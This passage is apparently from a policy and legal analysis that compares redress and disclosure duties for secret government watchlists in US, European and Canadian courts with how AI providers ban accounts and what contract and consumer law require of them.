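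The redress process, DHS TRIP, covers only travel problems. Someone who suspects that the watchlist led to a frozen bank account or a tense traffic stop can write to a member of Congress, an ombudsman or an inspector general. These offices mostly refer travel complaints back to DHS TRIP, and officials told GAO that writing to them generally doesn't change a listing or reveal whether someone is listed.

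A worker who loses a credential can appeal to the agency that took it away, but the appeal does not necessarily lead to a review of the watchlist entry. GAO recommended that the screening centre create procedures to gather updated information and review the person's listing in these cases.

### Where the corrections came from

Of the 289 inquiries about the watchlist, 21 were cases of mistaken identity. The other 268 applicants were on the list. The government removed 88 of them, downgraded 9 (for example, from the No Fly List to the Expanded Selectee List) and made no change for 171. In total, it removed or downgraded 97 of the 268, or 36%.

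This is more than three times the 10.6% overturn rate for Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026. But people banned by Anthropic find out when they try to log in, while most people on the watchlist can only guess, so different sorts of people complain, and the higher rate doesn't show that the watchlist contains more mistakes. The share who complain may be similar, though. If the 268 applicants came from the roughly 6,000 Americans on the list, about 4.5% of those Americans sought redress over those 22 months, while about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans drew an appeal.

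Very few people went beyond stage one. Nine asked for more information at stage two. By the end of September 2023, the government had downgraded one of them and had not decided the other eight cases. One person reached stage three and stayed on the list. The oversight board found that, as of April 2024, no stage-three review had led to a removal or a downgrade.

Nearly all the corrections therefore came at the stage where applicants knew least. They could send identity documents and describe what had happened at the airport, but they could not answer allegations they had not seen. In most cases they probably helped mainly by giving officials a reason to reopen the file.

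These numbers could also mean that stage one had already removed most of the people with good cases, leaving later reviewers with listings that deserved to stand. Nine cases, eight of them unfinished, are too few to show how well stage two works. Applicants may have contributed more to some of the 88 removals than this account suggests, because officials told GAO that new or exculpatory information can lead to removal. Applicants at stage two receive reasons only where the government thinks it can give them. If those reasons lacked detail, the lack of success at stage three is weak evidence of what people could achieve with fuller ones.

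GAO's figures don't separate unjustified listings from outdated ones. Just Security notes that the removals might reflect new information or persistent inaccuracy. Either way, routine reviews had not removed these 88 people before they complained. Some files may have gone out of date since their last review, but if reviews were frequent and thorough, it would be surprising for a third of the listed people who complained to qualify for removal when they did.

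The same share may not hold for all 6,000 listed Americans, because the people who complain are not a random sample. Neither are the people who appeal bans by AI providers. A random audit of listings would give a better estimate and would also help people who never complained.

After removing someone from the No Fly List, the government could put them back on it for substantially the same reasons, and people who come off a list may still face scrutiny elsewhere.

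### Recommendations and progress

The oversight board published its report on January 23, 2025. It asked the council of agencies that sets watchlist policy to adopt a protocol for periodic reviews, so that the screening centre would remove people who no longer belonged on the list. For Americans, it wanted a more active check of both the evidence against them and any mitigating information. It also suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearances see classified evidence on their clients' behalf. The report also proposed telling Americans that they are on the Selectee List if they file a complaint after repeated searches, though the board was divided on this.

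President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members within days. By April 2026 its only member was Williams, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). She had dissented from one of the watchlist recommendations. Board members can review classified material, so outside critics can't easily replace them in checking what agencies have done. It is unclear how many of the board's recommendations the agencies have carried out.

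GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, and all seven agreed with the ones addressed to them. Four are secret. Many of the rest address delay by having agencies set time frames for redress or monitor the ones they have. GAO recommended that the screening centre reword its requests to the National Counterterrorism Center to specify that it needs an answer, or at least a progress report, by the due date. It also recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of US persons every year and write down its procedures for handling redress. GAO also wants the agencies to start regularly reviewing how they apply the 2007 memorandum, and to update it where necessary.

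By August 2025 the agencies had carried out one of the 24 recommendations, which they had received only five months earlier. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office had taken steps to monitor how long it takes to handle redress inquiries. In January 2026 GAO made three more recommendations, all to the FBI, about how police report matches and learn the watchlist's rules. The FBI agreed with them, and GAO still listed them as open in February.

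## What US courts required of secret watchlists

The government added the second and third stages of the No Fly List procedure because it had lost a lawsuit. Ten people sued in 2010 after airlines refused to let them board. They relied on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the federal government from taking away anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Private companies don't have to follow this rule, but AI providers, like the judges who applied it, have to decide how much an accused person needs to know in order to respond when the accuser has a good reason for secrecy.

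### The Mathews test

Judges work out what due process requires by balancing three considerations, which come from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Judge Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, applied them to the No Fly List:

1. The private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far a further safeguard would probably reduce that risk.
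3. The government's interest, including the cost and burden of the further safeguard.

Judges weigh each proposed safeguard separately, so a person may be entitled to one but not another. If an airline has just turned a man away, telling him that he is on the list reveals little he hadn't guessed, and it lets him start to contest the listing. Letting him cross-examine an informant might expose more mistakes, but it could also endanger the informant.

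The second consideration depends on an error rate, and nobody gave the judges in *Kashem* a reliable one. Two expert witnesses for the plaintiffs, one a forensic psychiatrist who advises intelligence agencies, said they knew of no method that could reliably predict terrorism. Fisher mostly asked whether more disclosure would have helped the four people in front of him, which is a much narrower question than how many listings are wrong. He did not estimate that number.

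### Who is entitled to a fair procedure

Courts do this balancing only if the government has taken away someone's liberty or property, and most people on the wider watchlist can't show that it has. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), 23 people complained of delays and detentions lasting from a few minutes to twelve hours. Officers at the border ordered one of them out of his car, handcuffed him, put him in a very cold room and then questioned him for hours. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, held that none of this amounted to a loss of liberty, because nobody has a constitutional right to convenient travel. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Sixth and Tenth Circuits had already upheld watchlists of this kind.

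Damage to reputation isn't enough either. Under the stigma-plus rule, which comes from *Paul v. Davis* (1976), someone whom the government has publicly labelled must also show that it took away or altered a legal right or status. A person whom officials label and then forbid to buy alcohol can meet this test, because state law had previously allowed the purchase. In *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, Judge Pillard (2026) applied the rule to Saad bin Khalid, an American on the No Fly List who said the listing had harmed his reputation. Khalid lost on this point because he had not identified any legal right or status that the government had also taken away or altered.

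Courts have been less willing to let officials use a listing as evidence for something else. In *Abu Irshaid v. Garland*, in the Eastern District of Virginia, several listed travellers lost their due process claims, but one of them, Osama Abu Irshaid, could continue with a claim about his phones. Border officers had kept one phone for months and taken another away for hours, apparently to copy the contents. The government argued that his place on the watchlist gave the officers reasonable suspicion. The court disagreed, because a listing shows at best that someone had grounds for suspicion when the person was nominated, which may be months or years ago, and these officers allegedly knew only that his name was on the list. The same objection applies to an AI provider that counts an old flag towards a new penalty.

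### From *Latif* to *Kashem*

Before 2015, a traveller who complained about being refused boarding eventually received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that he was on the No Fly List. The letter gave no reasons and no assurance that he could fly in future. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), Judge Anna Brown of the federal trial court in Oregon held that this procedure violated due process.

The private interest was clear. Brown listed what the plaintiffs had lost, including long periods with their spouses and children, medical care, jobs, and the chance to attend weddings and funerals. The risk of error was also serious, because a person who doesn't know whether he is on a list, or why, can do very little to correct a mistake. The government responded by adopting the present procedure, which provides notice, reasons and a chance to reply. It also told several of the plaintiffs that they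 were not on the list.

Four plaintiffs, all US citizens, were still on it. They received letters under the new procedure, answered them, lost, and went back to court to argue that the procedure was still unfair. Their appeal became *Kashem v. Barr*, which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, decided in 2019. Fisher found that the plaintiffs had a substantial interest in flying and that the government had interests "of the highest order" in fighting terrorism and keeping its evidence secret. He then went through the safeguards one at a time:

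| Safeguard | Did due process require it? | Conditions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of being on the list | Yes | The plaintiffs did not ask for notice before the ban took effect |
| Statement of reasons | Yes, and normally a full one | The government may withhold a reason only if it is classified, truly affects national security, and leaves no practical way to reduce the unfairness, such as an unclassified summary |
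| Unclassified evidence | Yes, as a general rule | Summaries will do only where officials can't separate the secret material from the rest |
| Chance to reply | Yes | A written reply was enough in this case |
| Judges' access to the secret record | Yes, where they need it | The government must explain what it withheld, why, and why no milder measure would work |
| Classified evidence | No, if the government meets the conditions for withholding a reason | The original documents might have revealed the names of cooperating witnesses |
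| A lawyer with a security clearance | Not in this case | Nothing in the record showed that any plaintiff had one, but courts may use this measure |
| Live hearing with witnesses | Not in this case | Questioning might have exposed foreign sources or intelligence techniques, but another case might need a hearing |
| Clear and convincing evidence | No | Congress told the TSA to stop people who "may be" a threat, so reasonable suspicion was enough |

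Fisher's rule on disclosure is demanding, but these plaintiffs gained nothing from it. The government had given them summaries but none of the original evidence, not even the unclassified parts. The judges read the secret files and concluded that any error was harmless, because the missing material would not plausibly have helped the plaintiffs to undermine their listings. The plaintiffs couldn't dispute this without seeing the material. Similarly, a judge who reads a transcript without hearing from the accused person has to guess how he would explain it, and may miss an innocent explanation that he would have given at once. In the court's favour, three of the four plaintiffs had received fairly detailed summaries, and none of the four had sent any evidence with his reply.

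Fisher also conceded that the government had found no earlier case in which reasonable suspicion justified such a serious and indefinite restriction. Police can stop someone in the street under the same standard, but usually only for minutes. The plaintiffs pointed out that officials could bar someone from flying even if they believed he was probably harmless. Fisher answered that Congress had chosen to accept that risk.

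The plaintiffs also complained that the list's criteria don't explain what associations, foreign travel or online activity might put someone on it. Fisher called this a valid concern, but he held that anyone who had done what the government alleged, such as training with a militant group in Somalia, would have known that it would raise suspicion. That reasoning works for someone who did those things, but a person who never went to Somalia can't use the allegation to work out what drew attention to him.

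### How much detail a person needs to reply

The government gave the fourth plaintiff in *Kashem* a one-sentence explanation, which said it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his travel to Yemen in 2010. It gave the judges a fuller explanation in secret, and they agreed that it could not safely tell him more. They also relied on classified information he had not seen to hold that he had fair notice that his conduct would raise suspicion.

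The government sent Tarhuni, another American on the No Fly List, almost the same sentence, but about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He replied with a detailed description of what he had done there. The government then removed him from the list, citing information that included his reply. Pillard briefly described Tarhuni's case when explaining why Khalid's reply had not been enough.

In Khalid's letter, officials said they were concerned about his association with a terrorist organisation, which the published summary did not name. They also doubted that he had been candid in a 2012 FBI interview about his contacts and activities in Pakistan since 2008. Khalid said he was 16 or 17 at the time, so some of the questions covered when he was 12 or 13. His lawyer wrote that he had been truthful as far as he could remember and had no association with foreign terrorists. In June 2022 the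 head of the TSA kept him on the list.

These cases suggest that a short statement of reasons can be useful if it contains a fact that the person can check against his own life. Tarhuni's statement gave a country and two years, so he could say where he went, whom he met and what he did. It's much harder to prove that you have no link to an unnamed organisation, and a guilty person would send the same general denial as an innocent one.

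The evidence is thin, though. Tarhuni's reply was only part of the information that led to his removal, and the secret evidence against him may have been weaker. The man who went to Yemen also knew the country and the year. He contested the reasons without sending evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether a detailed account of his trip would have changed anything.

### Deciding on evidence the person never saw

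Khalid asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to overturn the TSA's order. The government filed a redacted record in public and gave the rest only to the judges. On April 14, 2026, the court let the government keep that material secret and relied on it to rule against him.

Pillard wrote that courts may rely on such evidence only in the most extraordinary circumstances. The government must invoke a recognised privilege, show a compelling need for secrecy and first make public as much as it safely can. For police material and sensitive aviation-security information, officials explained in sworn statements why they could not release more. They gave no specific justification for withholding the classified documents, so the judges read them and decided for themselves whether the government had classified them properly.

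Judges who read the secret record can catch an agency that relies on an impermissible reason or contradicts its own files. Pillard said the record confirmed that the TSA had used only permissible factors in Khalid's case. But judges are much less likely to notice that a plausible report is false. Khalid thought the case against him probably rested on statements by his estranged mother, which he called inherently unreliable. If he was right, he could have explained the family quarrel in detail. The court upheld the order without discussing whether his guess was correct.

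The standard of review also made his task harder. Listing someone on reasonable suspicion requires little evidence, and a court then asks only whether a reasonable person could accept that evidence as adequate.

The D.C. Circuit also gave less weight to the private interest than the Ninth Circuit did. Fisher had observed that flying is often the only practical way to travel long distances. Pillard, following an earlier decision of her court, reasoned that Khalid, who was then living in Pakistan, could use other kinds of transport, and that national security outweighed his "individual travel preferences".

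This decision upheld the procedure but did not settle which parts of it the law requires. The detailed duties to disclose come from *Kashem*, which binds courts only in the Ninth Circuit. Elsewhere, the government's current practice of giving some reasons is better established than a duty to give full reasons where possible.

### When the government removes someone during a lawsuit

An agency can try to end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. He alleged that FBI agents there told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help him get off it if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused, and sued while stranded in Sweden. In 2016 the government took him off the list and asked the court to dismiss the case. It later promised not to relist him based on "currently available information".

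In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that removing Fikre from the No Fly List was not enough to end his lawsuit. A defendant who stops the disputed conduct has to show that it can't reasonably be expected to happen again. *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) reports that Justice Gorsuch called this a "formidable burden". The government had promised only not to relist Fikre for what he had already done, so he still didn't know whether doing the same things again, such as attending the same mosque, would put him back on the list.

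The ruling was provisional and did not decide whether the original listing was lawful. But the court recognised that quietly reversing a restriction can leave part of the harm in place. A security engineer whose account is restored without explanation has a similar problem, because she doesn't know whether she will lose it again if she goes back to the same work.

The decision soon helped Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran who drives trucks in Oklahoma. The government had told him that its concerns included training he had taken part in and a 2015 arrest in Turkey, near the Syrian border. It rejected his written answer in 2019 but removed him from the No Fly List in 2020. In 2022, the Fourth Circuit ruled that the removal had ended his claims about that list. In *Long v. Bondi*, Judge Rushing (2025) held that *Fikre* required the court to revive those claims.

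Long could also challenge his place on the wider watchlist, because the TSA had refused him credentials he needed for work. The judges decided only that this injury was concrete enough for a court to hear the case. They sent his claims back to the trial court without ruling on the merits, including whether the government had denied him due process. Judge Gregory, who dissented in part, would also have counted as an injury the sharing of Long's status with local police, who had stopped him five times in about three months. By then Long had been in litigation for ten years, and the courts were still working out which of his claims they could hear.

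Removal from the list can still end a narrower case. Rushing explained that the D.C. Circuit had dismissed a petition by Moharam, who asked only for the reversal of the TSA's order keeping him on the list. The screening centre had since removed him, so no order was left to reverse.

### Which court may review the listing

Under federal law, people must challenge the TSA's final No Fly List decisions directly in an appeals court, which works from the written record and does not normally hear witnesses. Challenges to the screening centre's decisions about the wider watchlist must go to a trial court. Fisher acknowledged that trial courts are better equipped to establish facts, but he thought the statute required this division.

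Khalid challenged his placement on both the watchlist and the No Fly List, and the D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges on the same day. In the second case, *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), Judge Henderson wrote for a 2–1 majority that the trial court could not hear his watchlist claim while the TSA's order keeping him on the No Fly List stood. Everyone on the No Fly List must also be on the watchlist, so a trial judge who removed Khalid from the watchlist would automatically remove him from the No Fly List too. That would in effect cancel a TSA order that only an appeals court may cancel. Khalid therefore had to defeat the No Fly listing first, which he had just failed to do.

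Pillard, who had written the other decision against Khalid, dissented. She argued that a trial judge would be giving orders to the screening centre, not the TSA. That might make the TSA's order pointless, but the centre could do the same at any time by choosing to remove Khalid from the watchlist. She warned that the majority had left Khalid with no court to hear his claim about the watchlist.

Pillard also disagreed with Henderson about what the TSA checks. Henderson reasoned that the head of the TSA must have been satisfied that Khalid belonged on the watchlist, since the No Fly List has stricter criteria. Pillard found nothing in the record to show that the TSA examines whether someone belongs on the watchlist. The TSA starts from the centre's answer to that question and may not see everything in the centre's files.

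If those files contain a false report and the TSA receives only a recommendation based on it, a court reviewing the TSA's record is unlikely to find the mistake. This seems the stronger argument, because the centre holds most of the evidence and therefore most of the possible errors.

Both judges expected the practical effect to be limited. Each time the centre reviews Khalid's listing, its new decision replaces the TSA's order, so he could immediately sue the centre again. He would lose that option if he went back through the redress process and received another TSA order. A listed person who wants a trial court to examine the evidence may therefore do better to avoid the redress process.

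## What European and Canadian courts required when evidence was secret

In *Kashem*, US judges let the government keep a man on the No Fly List after telling him only that it was concerned about his trip to Yemen. European judges have required more disclosure. A government may hide its sources and much of its evidence, but it must give the person a gist, a summary of the secret case full enough for him to answer it. A government that refuses may have to drop the measure against him.

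### The minimum a person must know

The rule grew out of the UK's response to the September 11 attacks. Parliament first let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. From 2005 it let them impose control orders instead, which restricted suspects' movements and at their strictest came close to house arrest. The minister needed reasonable grounds to suspect someone of involvement in terrorism, much the same standard as for the US watchlist. Suspects and their lawyers saw only the "open" material, while judges also saw "closed" material, which sometimes contained the whole case against the suspect.

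In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), eleven detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court accepted that the government had strong reasons for secrecy, but still required it to tell each man enough about the allegations for him to give useful instructions to the lawyer representing him in the closed hearings. A hearing was unfair if the material disclosed to the detainee contained only general assertions and the decision depended on the secret material.

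Four months later, nine judges of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this rule to control orders in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). The open case against AF alleged links with Islamist extremists. He showed that his links with the people it named were innocent, and both sides agreed that the open material could not justify the order. This did not help him, because the real case against him was in the closed material.

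The House of Lords also required a gist when the secret evidence was so strong that no answer could help. Lord Justice Sedley, dissenting in the court below, had warned that it is "seductively easy" to find a case unanswerable after hearing only one side. The US judges in *Kashem*, by contrast, called any error harmless on roughly the ground that no answer could have helped.

Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, was less worried about this because he thought experienced judges could have applied the exception without much risk of injustice. He supported a fixed rule for other reasons. Reasonable suspicion requires so little that it may rest on facts the suspect could innocently explain, and judges can't reliably identify those cases. He also thought suspects and their families would resent a punishment nobody had explained to them, and that the public would have to take the system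 on trust.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, adopted a similar minimum in 2013 in the case of ZZ, a French-Algerian man married to a British citizen. He had lived lawfully in the UK for 15 years, and the government cancelled his right of residence after he left the country, according to Agence Europe's *Court explains reasons for refusing entry into member state*. The court ruled that the government must always disclose the essence of the grounds for its decision. The government may withhold the supporting evidence if disclosing it would endanger someone or reveal methods of investigation, but it must prove that secrecy is necessary. The national court must then consider whether the withheld evidence deserves less weight because the person could not respond to it.

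When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal held that confidentiality could never justify withholding the essence of the grounds, as WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) reports. An AI provider could similarly tell users what conduct it objects to without revealing how its classifier found it. But Phillips limited his conclusion to people facing consequences about as severe as a control order, and losing a chatbot account is rarely that serious.

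### How specific the allegations must be

Two later cases also show what is and isn't specific enough. In *Kadi II* (2013), the EU court reviewed a decision to keep freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of supporting al-Qaeda. In *Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020), the Strasbourg court considered the expulsion of two Pakistani students. Both judgments are on the legal database BAILII.

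| Allegation | Case | Specific enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates | *A and Others* | Yes | He could give an alibi or another reason for being there |
| A man had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before coming to the UK | *AF* | No | He could only deny it |
| Kadi was a major shareholder in a named Bosnian bank, where people might have planned an attack on a US facility in Saudi Arabia | *Kadi II* | Yes | It identified the bank and the alleged plot |
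| Kadi owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists or employed them | *Kadi II* | No | It gave no firm, date or extremist's name |
| The students' conduct fell under certain numbered legal provisions | *Muhammad* | No | It didn't mention any conduct |

The training camp allegation is short and does not reveal who reported the man or how, but like the letter Tarhuni received, it gives him a place and dates to answer. The man with the "jihadi pedigree", an Iraqi known as AE, received fairly long allegations, but nearly all of them were too general to answer.

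If a provider tells a user only that she broke its cybersecurity policy, she knows the rule but has to guess which of her actions broke it. Such a notice is closest to what the students in the Romanian case received.

### Proving at least one reason

Because a specific allegation can still be false, the court in *Kadi II* required the authorities to prove at least one reason that was enough by itself to justify the listing. Kadi did not have to prove his innocence. The authorities did not have to produce their whole file, but they could not refuse to show the judges evidence because it was secret.

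The United Nations put Kadi on its sanctions list in October 2001 at the request of the United States, and the EU then added him to its own list. After the EU lost an earlier case in 2008, the European Commission, its executive body, sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the EU list. The Commission had no evidence apart from the summary.

The EU judges rejected the allegation about the Albanian firms as too vague. They found the other four specific enough, and Kadi had answered them in detail. He answered the claim that his charitable foundation had joined al-Qaeda in June 2001 with documents indicating that it had stopped operating by 1998. The Commission argued that the foundation could still have joined, because a legal entity can outlast its activities, but it produced no evidence that the foundation had done so.

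Another allegation was that a man Kadi had hired in 1992 had ties to Osama bin Laden. Kadi acknowledged hiring the man but said he had no reason at the time to suspect him. The judges thought this might have been enough for the original listing, but it could not by itself justify keeping Kadi on the list in 2008, so many years later. The remaining two allegations also lacked evidence, and the EU lost. The UN had already removed Kadi from its list after a review by its sanctions ombudsperson.

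An AI provider that bans someone because another company named them as an attacker could be in the Commission's position. It could pass on the other company's reason, but if the user gave a detailed answer, the provider would have nothing to check it against.

### Safeguards that offset secrecy

The two students in *Muhammad* had almost no chance to defend themselves. On the evening of December 4, 2012, they received a summons to appear in court at nine the next morning. The court told them the file was secret and ordered their expulsion. A day later the Romanian intelligence service issued a press release with more detail about the allegations than the students had heard in court.

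The Strasbourg judges first asked whether Romania had justified the secrecy. An independent body should have examined whether these particular facts needed protection, but Romanian law did not let the courts do this on their own initiative. The press release also undermined the claim that secrecy was necessary.

The judges then asked whether other safeguards made up for what the students didn't know. They considered how much information the students had received, whether anyone had explained their rights, whether they had an effective lawyer, and whether an independent body could check the secret evidence. Safeguards must be stronger when people receive less information or face more serious consequences.

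Romania allowed lawyers with security clearance to read the file, but nobody told the students this. Very few lawyers had clearance, and the bar association did not publish their names. The students' own lawyers couldn't realistically have obtained clearance in time, because the process took longer than these cases normally lasted. Senior, independent judges had heard the case, which counted in Romania's favour but was not enough to prevent the Strasbourg court from finding a violation.

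This approach is more flexible than the fixed minimum in *AF*. The students had received no specific allegation, but that did not automatically win them the case, because the judges then looked for other safeguards. *Concurring Opinion of Judge Elósegui* agrees with the result but calls for a clearer distinction between the core of the right and the balancing of safeguards. That concern seems justified, because if enough safeguards could make up for any amount of secrecy, the person might be left with nothing to answer.

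The European Court of Human Rights has also applied this reasoning to the loss of a job. In *Case of Corneschi v. Romania* (2022), a man had lost his security clearance and then his post. Neither he nor his lawyer had seen the classified information behind the decision, and the court held that other safeguards had not made up for this.

### Special advocates

A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who represents a person's interests in hearings that the person can't attend. In the UK, the government gives the secret evidence to the court and the special advocate and explains why it should stay secret. The advocate can argue that more of it should be open, challenge the evidence itself and question the government's witnesses. The person keeps an ordinary lawyer for the open hearings.

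Special advocates can talk freely to the person only until they receive the closed material. After that they need the court's permission, because even a question can reveal something secret. For example, if the file contains a photograph of a suspect outside a particular café and his advocate asks whether he ever goes there, he may realize that someone was watching the café.

This rule prevents the advocate from asking the most important questions. The special advocates in *AF* cited with approval a High Court judge who said that advocates can usually test whether evidence is reliable and consistent, and suggest innocent interpretations. They can't supply an explanation that only the suspect knows. The man in the photograph may have been meeting his sister, but his advocate can't find out. The trial judge in AF's case found that the advocates had done all they reasonably could, but that their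 efforts were ineffective without AF's instructions.

The advocates also told the House of Lords that they rarely won arguments for more disclosure. Judges did not weigh the harm of disclosure against the unfairness of secrecy, and they could treat disclosure as harmful even if it only strengthened a suspicion the person already had, such as that his phone was tapped. Baroness Hale, who had earlier expected the system to produce fair hearings in most cases, admitted she had been "far too sanguine". The government's lawyer thought the Strasbourg court had underestimated special advocates, and said they could do useful work even for a client who knew very little.

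A gist of the main allegations addresses part of this problem. Before the advocate opens the secret file, a suspect who knows those allegations can tell the advocate where he was and whom he met.

### Canada's security certificates and no-fly list

The UK modelled its special advocates on a Canadian procedure that the Strasbourg court had praised in 1996. However, Canada had no such advocates in its security certificate system, which the government uses to detain and deport non-citizens it considers dangerous. A judge could approve a certificate on evidence that the person had never seen and that nobody had challenged on their behalf. The Supreme Court of Canada held this unconstitutional in *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007), and Parliament responded by adding special advocates to the system.

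The same court upheld the new system in *Canada v. Harkat* (2014), but only by interpreting it to require a minimum level of disclosure. The person must receive summaries that let him instruct his own lawyers and guide the special advocates. If the government can't safely disclose that much, it must withdraw the evidence concerned, even if this ends the case. The court also told judges to be generous in letting special advocates communicate with the person after reading the secret file. Mohamed Harkat lost because the court agreed that his certificate was reasonable.

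Unlike the American no-fly list, Canada's doesn't automatically stop a listed person from flying. Each time they try to travel, the public safety minister decides whether to require extra screening, refuse boarding or do nothing. CTV News' *B.C. pair on Canada's no-fly list lose appeal* reported that Bhagat Singh Brar and Parvkar Singh Dulai could not board flights in Vancouver in 2018. They asked the minister to remove them from the list, were refused, and went to court.

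The appellants also lost in the Federal Court of Appeal, in *Singh Brar v. Canada (Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024). The judges found that the trial court had disclosed as much as it could and that its procedures were well beyond adequate. The trial court had used amici curiae, lawyers who see the secret evidence and help the judge test it.

The trial court could also receive new evidence, which US appeals courts normally do not accept when reviewing a No Fly listing. This helps a traveller who has found a document that clears him, but it also helps the government. Brar and Dulai objected when the minister introduced new evidence against them, and the appeal judges saw no abuse in it.

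Brar sought a further appeal, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear his case on February 27, 2025 (*Bhagat Singh Brar v. Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness*). The 2024 decision therefore stands. In that decision, the appeal judges assumed for the sake of argument that the list limited the men's constitutional right to move freely, and held that any such limit was justified. They said a future court should hear full argument on whether the list affected that right at all.

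### Automated matching of air passengers

The EU court has also dealt with suspicion that starts with a computer match, which is closer to an AI provider's flag. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to national units, whose software compares it with police databases and with preset criteria for identifying possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, 2022). The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

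One reason for caution was the number of false positives. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were wrong matches, so its precision was at most about 17%. The court required a person to review each match individually, using clear and objective criteria, before the unit passes it to other authorities. The reviewer's conclusion takes priority over the software's. Units must also document their reviews so that others can check them.

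The court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own criteria, or how those criteria were weighted, without human involvement. It reasoned that people might be unable to explain why such a system had flagged a particular traveller, which could leave that person without an effective legal remedy. A misuse classifier can raise the same problem even if it never changes after training, because its developers may be unable to say exactly why it gave a conversation a high score.

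Officials don't have to show a flagged traveller the criteria while they are still handling her case. But they must let her understand how the criteria and the software work, so that she can decide whether to go to court, for example because she suspects discrimination. If she goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the software applied them. She must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

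### What the minimum costs governments

The British government told the Strasbourg court that an absolute right to disclosure would put one person's rights above the public's safety. For example, an informant might report that a man discussed an attack at a meeting only the two of them attended. Stating when and where they met would expose the informant, but a vaguer statement might not give the man enough to answer. With an absolute right to disclosure, the government would have to risk the informant's life or drop the order, even if a judge found the evidence convincing.

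Lord Hoffmann voted with the other judges in *AF* only because the UK had agreed to accept Strasbourg's rulings. He thought the Strasbourg ruling that applied was wrong and might destroy the control order system. He wrote that every procedure carries some risk of error, and that a slight chance that a suspect could answer the secret evidence did not justify leaving dangerous people unrestricted.

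The National Archives' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, a later judgment in the same litigation, confirms that the minister or her successor revoked two of the orders because of the House of Lords' decision. This is good evidence that the rule can end a restriction the government wanted to keep. It doesn't show whether revoking the orders made the public less safe, because nobody outside the closed hearings knows how strong the evidence was.

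US courts place more of this burden on the accused person. Under *Kashem*, someone can stay on the list even if the government withholds a reason completely. The man who had gone to Yemen would have had a stronger argument under *AF*, because he never learned what he had allegedly done there. Khalid's summary did not name the terrorist organisation, which is much the same fault as in the allegation about Kadi and unnamed extremists. Neither man would necessarily have won in Europe, because a ban on flying is less severe than house arrest, so judges might have required less disclosure.

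A mandatory gist may also be less of a burden than governments expect. Baroness Hale observed in an earlier case that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, had found they could disclose more than they first thought. Romania's press release is an extreme example. *Kadi II* also requires proof of only one sufficient reason, so an authority with several reasons for a restriction can keep its most sensitive evidence secret, drop the allegations that depend on that evidence, and defend the restriction with a reason it can safely explain.

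## Which legal duties bind AI providers

A government may owe a suspect a gist of the case against them, but the constitutional and human rights behind that duty mostly don't bind private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that a private company has constitutional duties only in a few circumstances, such as when it performs a function that traditionally only governments performed, when the government compels it to act, or when the two act together. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat YouTube as part of the government just because the public uses it to speak. An AI provider that bans an account under its own rules would be at least as hard to sue on constitutional grounds as YouTube was.

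A customer cut off by a government order can at least argue that officials owed it a fair procedure. In June 2026 a company called Legion sued the US government over a directive that had ended its access to Anthropic's models. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic was not a party to the suit and that, by its account, officials believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. A user whom Anthropic bans on its own initiative has to rely on her contract, on consumer law and, in Europe, on statutes about online services and personal data.

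### Contracts and consumer law

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* let the company suspend or close an account if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that the user broke the terms, that the law requires the company to act, or that the user's use of the service could cause risk or harm to anyone. The engineer who asked Claude to search a compiled program for flaws broke no rule, but a provider with similar terms could still say that her request created a risk. She could reply that a classifier's score alone is not a reasonable basis for closing an account.

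OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to warn users before closing their accounts, so that they can export their data. It need not do so where a warning is "not appropriate", where it reasonably believes that continued access would cause damage, or where the law forbids a warning. "Not appropriate" could cover almost any suspected attacker. Users may appeal and may sue in their local courts.

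People who use an individual account for work have much less protection. OpenAI's terms require them to bring claims in San Francisco courts, exclude lost profits, and cap the company's liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. A freelancer who had paid $240 in the past year could recover at most $240, however many clients she lost, unless her country's law overrides the cap. Separate business terms cover OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models.

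EU consumer law limits what a company can put in its terms of service. Under a 1993 directive, a clause doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against her. The directive's list of suspect clauses includes any that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down Facebook's terms on suspending accounts because they lacked a fair procedure. The court ruled that, except in narrow cases, Facebook had to tell users before suspending them, give the reason, let them reply and then decide again.

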